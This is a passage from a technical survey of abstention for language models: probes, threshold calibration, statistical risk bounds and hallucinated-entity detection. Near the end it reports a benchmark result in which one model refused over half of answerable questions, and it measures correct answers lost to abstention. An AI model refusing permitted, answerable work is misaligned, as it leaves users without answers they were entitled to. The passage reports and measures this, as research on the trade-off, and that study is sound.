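*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual scores can be misleading in this situation. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right, the first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second gives correct answers to 72% of all questions, and the first to just under 5%. Neither the wrong-answer rate nor the correct-answer rate shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99%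 accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the probe's threshold to match the trained model's coverage, then compare the two risks.

At a fixed coverage, a system can have lower risk for only two reasons. It may produce fewer wrong answers in the first place, or it may be better at picking out the wrong ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

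risk at coverage c = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of errors that training corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

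With the top two bands of the running example, c is 0.55 and the system withholds 450 answers, of which 266 are wrong, so G_dis is 0.591. A probe on its own does not change any answers, so G_ans is 0. The formula gives 0.545 − 0 − 0.818 × 0.591 = 0.062, the same 6.2% as before. If further training corrected 10 of the 34 released errors and changed nothing else, G_ans would be 10/550 and the risk would fall to 4.4%, even though the system abstained on the same questions.

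Zhang and colleagues first applied this split to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and an adjustable reward for abstaining, here 0. They compared it with thresholds on the original model's answers in nine settings. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when the threshold used the model's average token probability. The share was 75% when the model judged its own answer, 85% with semantic entropy and 84% for TruthRL. So TruthRL was no better at deciding when to abstain than thresholding a good score. Its advantage came from G_ans, which averaged 5.1 percentage points.

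### Thresholds against abstention training

This result suggests training the model only to answer correctly, then using a threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Then they fitted a linear probe to the trained model's hidden state at the last token of each answer.

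They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which the models had to answer from memory. The comparison included TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining and two other abstention-training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on reference answers followed by a statement that it is sure or unsure, depending on whether the original model got the question right. UCPO uses reinforcement learning and adjusts the value of abstaining during training. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions.

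The table gives the mean selective risk over the nine pairings of model and question set. Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained model in that row.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Probe on the original model | Probe refitted after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
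| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The third column is the relevant one for a developer who can't retrain the model. A probe on the original model beats R-Tuning and UCPO by 4 to 6 points but loses to TruthRL by 3 to 5. Accuracy training closes the gap with TruthRL. It lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of score on the original model, by 3.6 points on average.

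The refitted probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where its risk was 5.1 points lower on average. On the other two models, its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, TruthRL had the lower risk at all three rewards, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The threshold is therefore better described as matching TruthRL on risk than as beating it.

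The clearer advantage of a threshold is that changing it can move the system anywhere along its curve. By contrast, each change to TruthRL's reward for abstaining required training a new model, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine settings. In a further experiment on Qwen2.5, coverage dropped abruptly when the reward was raised from −1 to −0.9, and later increases had little or no consistent effect.

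A probe can also filter the answers that TruthRL gives. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes had lower risk than the refitted probe at low coverage on two of the question sets, so abstention training may still help there. But the probe can only reduce coverage further, because the model gave no answers to the questions it declined.

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often made the model's own signs of uncertainty less informative, especially in Llama. AUROC would exaggerate this side effect. The AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, including many where AUROC fell. The probe degraded less than the other scores, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model.

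Zhang and colleagues counted only questions to which every method gave a valid answer. The original models gave invalid answers most often, so if anything the exclusion helps the probe on the original model. A language model marked the answers and agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers, and it made them about equally often for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so the measured risks are probably somewhat too high for all three. It is less certain whether the results hold for other uses, because the tests cover only short factual questions and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, questions with retrieved documents and agents to future work.

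### When a probe adds to other signals

Systems often have other evidence about whether an answer is correct, such as token probabilities or agreement between samples. A probe is worth adding only if it improves the risk–coverage curve that this evidence already gives.

Semantic entropy detects errors when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Phillips and colleagues call these answers confidently wrong. In their tests, many of Qwen's answers to trivia questions had a semantic entropy of zero. Some of these were right and others wrong, so no entropy threshold could separate them. A probe gave these answers a range of scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones.

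Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token. They then used a two-input logistic regression to combine the probe's output with semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the E-AURCs on TriviaQA, where lower is better.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
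| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.073 |

The combination beat semantic entropy on Qwen and Gemma, where the probe was already better than semantic entropy. On Llama and Ministral it made the curve slightly worse. Across all three question sets, which also included biomedical and medical exam questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved E-AURC in 7 of 12 cases. It helped on all three sets for Qwen and Gemma, on one for Ministral and on none for Llama. The worst result was for Ministral on the medical exam questions, where E-AURC rose from 0.161 to 0.271. Ministral answered only 23% of those questions correctly, and the probe alone was little better than chance.

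Combining two signals shouldn't hurt if the regression weights them properly, but this one may have given the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues fitted the regression on the same questions as the probe, and a probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones. They mention this bias and consider it mild. Fitting the combination on separate questions would avoid it.

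The case for adding a probe is stronger when drawing ten samples is impractical. Phillips and colleagues also trained a second probe to predict semantic entropy from the prompt, so both signals came from a single forward pass. Together, the two probes had a lower E-AURC than either one alone in 10 of 12 cases, although some of the gains were tiny. On TriviaQA, combining them lowered E-AURC below that of the better single probe for all four models, for example from 0.099 to 0.069 on Ministral.

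Adding a probe can also let a system meet a deployer's risk target when it otherwise could not. On the biomedical questions, Ministral's entropy-based curves did not fall below 15% risk at any useful coverage, but with the probe included, the system could meet stricter targets.

Kirin's experiments with a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, show how much the result depends on the information already available to the system. On 614 held-out answers to logic puzzles, Kirin compared a ranking based on surface features, such as length and token probabilities, with one that also used a probe. At 70% coverage, adding the probe reduced the selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, from 11.6% to 7.4%. At 95% coverage, the difference was within noise.

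That probe read all the reasoning up to the line with the final answer. The reasoning had often stated the conclusion by then, so the probe was scoring a largely finished answer.

Kirin's early probe, which read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on the logic puzzles and the first 96 on grade-school maths problems, was compared with a stronger baseline. The baseline used the length and token probabilities of each finished answer, facts about the question and how many of the other sampled answers agreed. Adding the probe to this baseline changed AURC by −0.0004 on the logic puzzles (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0005) and by +0.0004 on the maths problems (−0.0003 to 0.0010). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a gain of any practical size on either task.

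The early probe added some information beyond the agreement signal. Among logic answers that matched every other sample, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so even a fairly good ranking had few errors to remove. Kirin's result comes from one 2.6-billion-parameter model, and the baseline mixed agreement with other features, so its performance can't be attributed to agreement alone. The result is still a reason for a system that already samples several answers to test the probe against all the available signals combined before adding it.

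## Setting the threshold on held-out data

Each point on a risk–coverage curve is an estimate from a limited number of marked answers, and a developer who searches the curve for a good point tends to find one that looks good partly by chance. The developer therefore needs labelled questions that were not used to train the probe to set a threshold, and also needs an upper bound on the true risk if they have promised a certain error rate.

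### Three sets of questions

The developer divides the labelled questions into three sets. They use the first to train the probe and to make every other choice that affects the answers or their scores, including the layer the probe reads, the prompt, the sampling temperature, the grader and any curve that turns scores into probabilities. They then fix these choices, score the second set to pick a threshold, and run the system on the third set once to measure coverage and selective risk.

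*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the same separation for probes that flag misuse of Google's models. It uses a validation set to choose the threshold that minimises a weighted combination of the false positive rate and the share of harmful cases missed, then reports the same weighted error on separate test data.

All paraphrases of a question should go into the same set, since otherwise the probe is tested on questions it has effectively seen. The bounds below assume independent questions, so 60 questions in five wordings each should count as 60 questions, not 300.

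The third set is run only once because a developer who moves the threshold after a bad result has used those questions to set it. The questions then belong to the second set, and a fair test needs new questions.

### Choosing by percentile or by utility

To reach a target coverage c, the share of questions the model answers, the developer sets the threshold at the (1 − c) × 100th percentile of the held-out scores. For 55% coverage, that is the 45th percentile. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls this coverage-calibration. This step needs no correctness labels, so the developer can use a large sample of ordinary user questions. With 1,000 questions, the true coverage will usually be within about three percentage points of the target.

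A developer who has decided how heavily to penalize errors can instead choose the threshold with the highest measured utility. In the running example, this was the bottom of band 2 when abstentions carried no penalty.

Neither choice gives a reliable estimate of the true risk, because the developer uses the same answers to pick the threshold and to judge it. Suppose ten probes all have a true selective risk of 8% at the same coverage, and the developer measures each on a different 500 accepted answers. The measured risks will have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the lowest of the ten will be about 6.1% on average. A developer who picks that probe and reports 6.1% understates its true risk, because its lower measured risk is due to chance. The effect is weaker when choosing among thresholds on a single probe, because they share most of their accepted answers, but it doesn't disappear.

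Picking the threshold with the lowest observed risk is the worst approach, because it favours the left-hand end of the curve, where few answers are accepted and the estimates are unreliable. If the 20 highest-scoring answers are all correct, the observed risk is zero, but a true risk of nearly 14% would produce that result one time in twenty. Requiring the observed risk to be under a cap is better but still unreliable. With 550 accepted answers, a threshold whose true risk is 8% will have an observed risk of 7% or less about one time in five.

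### An upper bound on the true risk

The standard remedy is to compare the cap with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed risk. For a threshold fixed in advance, the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. If the developer sees k errors, the exact upper bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were b, so the bound is the risk at which that probability equals δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound is at or above the true risk in at least 95% of samples. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which most statistical software can compute as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

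A simpler formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

b = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This bound is easy to calculate, but it is never tighter than the exact bound and is much looser when error rates are low. The table shows both bounds for the running example, with a risk limit of 7% and 95% confidence.

| Lowest band answered | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound | Chance of so few errors if the true risk were 7% |
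|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 550 | 34 | 6.2% | 8.1% | 11.4% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 750 | 104 | 13.9% | 16.1% | 18.3% | above 0.99 |

The top two bands have an observed risk below 7%, but the true risk could plausibly be 8.1%, so they fail. The top band passes. With the Hoeffding bound, no band passes, so the system would have to abstain on every question.

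Requiring the guarantee reduces coverage from 55% to 30%, and the system withholds another 225 correct answers to avoid 25 errors. The wider threshold may still be safe, but its 550 accepted answers aren't enough to establish that. It would have passed if they had contained at most 28 errors. If the observed risk stayed at 6.2%, the developer would need about 2,700 accepted answers, and so would have to label nearly 5,000 questions. Raising the limit to 8.5% would also let both bands pass.

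A probe with finer scores would lose less. If band 2's answers all had different scores and its errors were evenly spread, a threshold at 40% coverage would accept 400 answers with 19 errors. The exact bound would then be 6.9%, just inside the limit.

### How many answers a limit requires

Some limits are out of reach however good the probe is, because the sample is too small. The best possible result is no errors at all. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and b is at most the limit α when

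n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% error limit at 95% confidence, the system needs 59 accepted answers without an error, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4. A 1% limit requires 299. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the number needed.

| Errors seen | Accepted answers needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
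| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These are accepted answers, so at 30% coverage, getting 299 of them takes about 1,000 labelled questions. The plan is also unreliable, because it fails if even one of the 299 is wrong. With a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, all 299 would be correct only about 22% of the time.

### Searching without spoiling the bound

The exact bound holds for one threshold chosen beforehand. If a developer computes it at 100 thresholds and takes the passing one that accepts the most answers, each unsafe threshold has its own chance of passing by luck. The cleanest fix is to choose a threshold on the second set by any method, then apply the bound to that threshold alone on the third set. In the running example, a fresh sample with 300 accepted answers would pass the 7% limit with up to 13 errors, so a threshold with a true risk of 3% would pass about 93% of the time. The drawback is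 that the developer gets only one attempt.

Other methods search and certify on the same data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposed an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, which sorts the m labelled examples by score and runs a binary search over the possible thresholds. At each step it computes the exact bound, then moves to a looser threshold if the bound is below the limit and to a stricter one otherwise. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, so the algorithm divides δ by that number. With 1,000 examples it makes ten tests at δ = 0.005 each. The top band of the running example still passes because its value in the table's last column, 0.002, is below 0.005.

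As printed, though, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed. In the running example, it alternates between the top band, which passes, and the top two bands together, which fail. Its tenth and last attempt is the top two, so it would return that threshold with a bound of 9.3%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the true risk is below the reported bound, but a developer with a 7% limit would want the passing threshold that allows the most answers. When every score is different, the last few candidates differ by only a few answers and the problem is negligible.

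The proof also has a gap, because it applies the bound at each step as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. From the second step on, the threshold depends on labels the search has already used, and dividing δ by the number of steps doesn't fully account for that.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers at 99.9% confidence, and the error on separate test images was below the reported bound in every case, which supports the approach. But the bounds are hard to reproduce. For a 1% limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the algorithm accepted about 3,900 of 5,000 images with about 31 errors and reported a bound of 0.99%. The binomial formula gives about 1.3% for those counts at δ = 0.001, even before any correction for repeated tests, so the published counts don't support the stated confidence.

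*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the search as multiple hypothesis testing. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the limit. The p-value, shown in the last column of the table above, is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the limit. Rejecting the hypothesis when the p-value is at most δ is the same as requiring the exact bound to be within the limit.

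One way to allow for testing many thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. For the same probe, the top band passes with the five band boundaries, where each test uses 0.01, but fails with a grid of 100 thresholds, where each test uses 0.0005.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this penalty. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, normally from strictest to loosest, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes. Because the order is fixed in advance, this is a single predetermined threshold, and it passes with probability at most δ. In the running example, the top band passes at 0.002 and the top two bands fail at 0.26, so testing stops there.

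The search must start at a threshold that accepts enough answers to pass. With a 7% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 42 answers fails even if none are wrong, and the search stops there without selecting a threshold. In a test on image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples. That was enough for their limit of 15% at 90% confidence, which requires at least 15 examples when there are no errors, but a 5% limit would require starting at a threshold that accepts more. Their method also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them.

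With either correction, the probability that all the passing thresholds are safe is at least 1 − δ. The developer can therefore use the same data to choose among them by any other criterion. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, although a poor probe reduces coverage.

### Methods built for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies these ideas to question answering in a method called CIC. CIC takes any uncertainty score, computes either the exact or the Hoeffding bound at each candidate threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. For the theorem to hold, the developer must fix the K candidate thresholds before seeing any results and test each at δ/K.

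The implementation instead scans every score observed in the calibration data and uses the full δ at each one. The stated justification is fixed sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, but the printed algorithm continues to the end and keeps the last threshold that passed. Neither the theorem nor fixed sequence testing covers that procedure. A developer can get the guarantee either by fixing the grid in advance and dividing δ across its thresholds, or by starting at a strict threshold, lowering it until one fails, and keeping the last one that passed before the failure.

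The experiments used seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with semantic entropy as the score instead of a probe, and 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. On multiple-choice commonsense questions with a 10% error limit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 77% of questions with an average error of 9.2% when the threshold was set with the exact bound. With the Hoeffding bound, it answered 72% with an average error of 7.9%. At a 5% limit, the exact bound produced a threshold in all 100 splits, compared with only 11 for the Hoeffding bound.

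An average error below the limit doesn't show that the guarantee held, because the guarantee concerns how often the risk exceeds the limit. The 9.2% average had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which suggests that about one split in eight had a test error above 10%. That doesn't show that the guarantee failed, because some of the variation comes from the test halves themselves.

The guarantee can hold even if most of the thresholds the procedure returns are unsafe, because returning no threshold counts as a success. In the results for Vicuna-13B with a 5% limit, 86 of the 100 splits produced no threshold, and the average test error in the other 14 was 5.5%. The 95% is the minimum probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the procedure won't return an unsafe threshold. The probability that a threshold is safe given that it passed can be lower. When a limit is barely achievable,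 a pass is more likely to be luck, and the developer should confirm it on new questions.

*COIN*, an earlier paper by Wang, Duan and colleagues, uses a stricter stopping rule. It requires the bound to be within the limit at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, and argues that this removes the need for a correction. The argument holds if the thresholds are fixed in advance and the search starts with enough accepted answers. Taken literally, no threshold could satisfy the rule at any practical limit, because the strictest observed score accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is correct, the exact bound is 95%.

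COIN also reports that the looser Hoeffding bound sometimes retained a larger share of correct answers than the exact bound, by 13 percentage points in one case. With the same data and confidence level, a looser bound can't certify a threshold that admits more answers. The difference probably comes from the scoring, which set the share retained to zero in any trial where the test error exceeded the limit. The exact bound brings the system closer to the limit, so more of its trials score zero.

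### Guarantees on average

The methods above give high-probability guarantees, under which at most a share δ of calibration samples lead to an unsafe threshold. Other methods control only the average risk over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. Suppose nine developers in ten end up with a true risk of 5% and the tenth with 25%, all at the same coverage. The average risk is 7%, so a guarantee that limits average risk to 7% holds. A guarantee that risk stays within 7% with 95% probability fails, because one developer in ten exceeds that limit. An average guarantee suits an organisation that sets many thresholds and cares about total errors, but it is less useful to a hospital that will set only one.

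Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get an average guarantee. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) applies it to probes that predict a property of the model's output from the prompt's hidden states. The method scores each possible label by how badly it fits, and the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these scores on a validation set. For a new question, the prediction set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold. If new questions are exchangeable with the validation set, meaning that their order carries no information, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

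A system can turn this into a form of conformal abstention by answering only when one label remains. However, the guarantee limits the error rate over all questions, so the rate among answered questions can be higher. With α = 0.1, the set may miss the true label on 10% of questions. If the system answers 40% of questions and all the misses are among those, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses, provided they never fall as the threshold loosens. One such loss is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. The rule picks the loosest threshold that keeps (errors + 1)/(questions + 1) within the limit. In the running example, the top two bands give 35/1,001, or 3.5%, and adding band 3 gives 10.5%, so a 7% limit allows answers in only the top two bands, for 55% coverage. That is almost twice the coverage of the 95% guarantee,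 but this guarantee is much weaker because abstentions count in the denominator.

The name "conformal risk control" can be confusing because *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a high-probability method based on the exact binomial bound.

Selective risk doesn't fit the original conformal rule because it can fall as well as rise when the system answers more. Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) tries to solve this by giving each accepted error a loss of 1 − α and each accepted correct answer a loss of −α. If the expected total is zero or less, selective risk is at most α. LEC chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the observed total at −1 or lower. With α set to 7%, the top two bands, which have 34 errors in 550 answers, have a total of 34 − 0.07 × 550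 = −4.5, so LEC would accept them.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to this rule, showing that its thresholds can have an average selective risk above the limit even with independent data. The total moves up and down along the curve, so choosing the widest threshold where it looks acceptable favours points where it has dipped by chance.

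The repair by Wang, Ye and colleagues starts from a threshold known to be safe by some margin and lets the search accept only a limited number of answers beyond it. The margin is coverage multiplied by the gap between the risk limit and the true risk. If the top band's true risk were known to be 3%, its margin would be 0.30 × (0.07 − 0.03) = 0.012, and their tighter formula would let the search accept nine more of the 1,000 questions. In practice, the developer has to certify the margin on separate data, which makes it smaller. They found useful gains in coverage on three question sets, but little room to expand when the margin was small.

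### Tied scores

If the system should answer only some of the questions that share a score, such as the 200 in band 3, a developer can assign every question a random number and use it to break ties. The number must not depend on whether the answer is correct, and the deployed system must break ties the same way, because the bound applies only to the rule that was tested.

Software can also create ties between scores that were originally different. The sigmoid squeezes high totals towards 1, and rounding its output to two decimals turns everything above about 0.995 into 1.00, so a strict threshold can't separate the answers in that range. Storing the totals from before the sigmoid avoids this.

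### Errors in the labels

All these bounds apply to the risk that the grader marks an answer wrong. If the grader passes one wrong answer in five and makes no other mistakes, a true risk of 8% appears as 6.4%. More data won't reveal the problem, because the bound will just tighten around 6.4%. Mistakes in the other direction reduce coverage. If the grader instead rejects one correct answer in twenty, a true risk of 3% appears as 7.9%, and a threshold that actually meets a 7% limit appears to fail it.

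The definition of a correct answer can matter more than the choice of bound. For open-ended trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, while the default in COIN was 0.7. Both tested Qwen2.5-14B. In Dong and Shinnou's test, the model answered every question with an error rate of 8.8%, while in COIN, 19% of its accepted answers were still wrong at a 23% limit. Other differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but a customer promised "at most 10% errors" would want to know which definition applied. Similarity is also a weak test for names and dates, where changing one word can make an almost identical sentence false.

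A developer can reduce the problem by having people check the accepted answers in the calibration set, which for the top band means 300 answers instead of 1,000. If the checks show that the grader misses at most a fifth of the errors among accepted answers, dividing the bound by 0.8 accounts for the missed errors and raises the top band's bound from 5.2% to 6.5%. The miss rate has to be measured on accepted answers, because wrong answers with high scores may also look right to a grader.

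### Topics and user groups

An overall guarantee can hold while one group has a much higher risk. Suppose 60 of the top band's 300 questions are about drug doses, and the model gets 6 of those wrong and 3 of the other 240 wrong. The band as a whole still passes, with an observed risk of 3% and a bound of 5.2%, but for the dose questions these figures are 10% and about 19%. Lenders and colleagues cite earlier work showing that abstention can improve overall accuracy while worsening results for some demographic groups.

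Salem and colleagues measured how often this happens with multiple-choice questions. They set a single threshold for a 10% limit, then changed the mix of groups in the test data. The threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Their alternative gives each group its own threshold. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, subject areas below and levels of difficulty within each area. The method divides δ by the number of groups and computes the exact bound for each group. A new question goes to its most specific group first. If that group has no valid threshold, or the score doesn't meet it, the question moves up to the next level.

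By the time a question reaches a broader group, the model has already answered the easy ones in the more specific groups, so a threshold set on the whole group would be too lenient for the remaining questions. Salem and colleagues therefore set it on the remaining questions only. Their strict version uses separate data for each level. The version they recommend reuses the same data, which keeps more coverage but weakens the guarantee. They put the loss at below 1% on average and about 0.34 in the worst case, which was on a small dataset and would leave very little of the guarantee.

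On a set of school science questions, the method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for two of the three models, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. Coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one overall threshold. On a harder question set, one of those two models abstained on every question and the other slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

Much of that drawback comes from sample size. With ten groups and 95% confidence overall, each group's test has to use δ = 0.005. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then takes 104 accepted answers without an error in every group, compared with 59 for a single threshold. Ten separate topics would need at least 1,040 accepted answers in total, so a developer with 1,000 labelled questions can't certify all ten this way even if every answer is correct. It makes more sense to choose the one or two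 groups where errors do the most harm, collect extra labels for those, and have the system abstain on them until there are enough labels.

All of these guarantees also depend on future questions coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which a developer can check only after release.

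## Measuring the correct answers lost to abstention

A threshold can keep errors within the limit and still withhold most of the model's correct answers. An upper bound on risk doesn't limit that loss, so the developer has to measure it separately.

### Two ways to count the loss

An abstention is false if the withheld answer was correct. The false-abstention rate is the share of all correct answers that the system withholds. In the running example, answering only the top two bands withholds 184 of the 700 correct answers, or 26%. This rate is easily confused with the share of abstentions that are false, which is 184 of 450, or 41%.

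| Lowest band answered | Correct answers withheld | False-abstention rate | Abstentions | Mistaken share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 409 | 58% | 700 | 58% |
| 2 | 184 | 26% | 450 | 41% |
| 3 | 54 | 8% | 250 | 22% |
| 4 | 9 | 1% | 100 | 9% |

The false-abstention rate measures how much of its usefulness the model loses to the threshold. The mistaken share measures how often an abstention withholds a correct answer. If people review the withheld answers, the mistaken share is also the share of their work spent on correct ones.

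The two are linked by

mistaken share = false-abstention rate × A / (1 − c),

where A is the model's accuracy when it answers everything and c is coverage. For the top two bands, this gives 0.263 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.41.

The share of abstentions that are mistaken therefore depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a probe always withholds 26% of correct answers and 89% of wrong ones, as in the example. If the model is right on 30% of questions, 11% of the abstentions are mistaken. If it is right on 95%, 85% are mistaken, even though the probe is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a developer upgrades the model and sees more mistaken abstentions, that alone doesn't show that the probe has deteriorated.

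Some benchmarks use a third denominator, the number of answerable questions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a HalluLens result in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but refused 56.77% of answerable questions. This figure isn't a false-abstention rate, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question, and some of the refusals probably prevented errors.

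### Detecting invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model is still generating text. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so a system can flag it as soon as it appears, whereas checking a full claim usually requires waiting until the sentence ends. The probe gives every token a risk score between 0 and 1, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

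To get labels, Obeso and colleagues prompted several models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and marked whether it found support for each one. The researchers counted unsupported entities as invented, so a true but obscure detail could count as an error.

The labels contain a lot of noise. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 729 of these (80.6%) but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities it checked.

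This noise limits how good any probe can appear. The only planted errors Claude missed were ones it didn't pick out for checking, and it correctly labelled all the others. Suppose it picks out 1,000 entities, of which 200 are invented. It would mark all 200 as invented, along with 126 of the 800 genuine ones. A perfect probe would flag only the 200, so its recall, the share of invented entities it catches, would be measured as 200 of 326, or 61%. A real probe's measured recall could therefore be too low, or too high if the probe has learned to repeat Claude's mistakes.

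Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and one trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the language model's weights. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a false positive rate of 10%, where a probe wrongly flags a tenth of the supported entities, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented ones.

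On short trivia questions, the LoRA probes had an AUROC above 0.96. That test was easier than real use, because it included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. It left out questions that the model got right only some of the time, where a threshold is most likely to make mistakes.

The adapters can also change the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, training them without a penalty for such changes lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a strong penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and the probe's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without the penalty.

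### The loss on short factual questions

Obeso and colleagues used this penalised version to decide when to abstain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's risk score exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer and abstained. Their appendix gives exact results for five models at a threshold of 0.5. The table's last three columns are calculated from those results, assuming that monitoring changed only which answers the system released.

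| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempts | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Stopped answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% | 7% |
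| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% | 5% |

For every 100 questions, monitoring Llama-3.3-70B avoided about 45 wrong answers and lost about 12 correct ones. Stopping the same number of answers at random would have lost 75% of the correct answers instead of 55%.

The monitor withheld 71% of Qwen's correct answers, but because Qwen had few correct answers, they made up only 5% of the answers it stopped. Both measures are needed because the 5% figure alone would make the monitor look very accurate.

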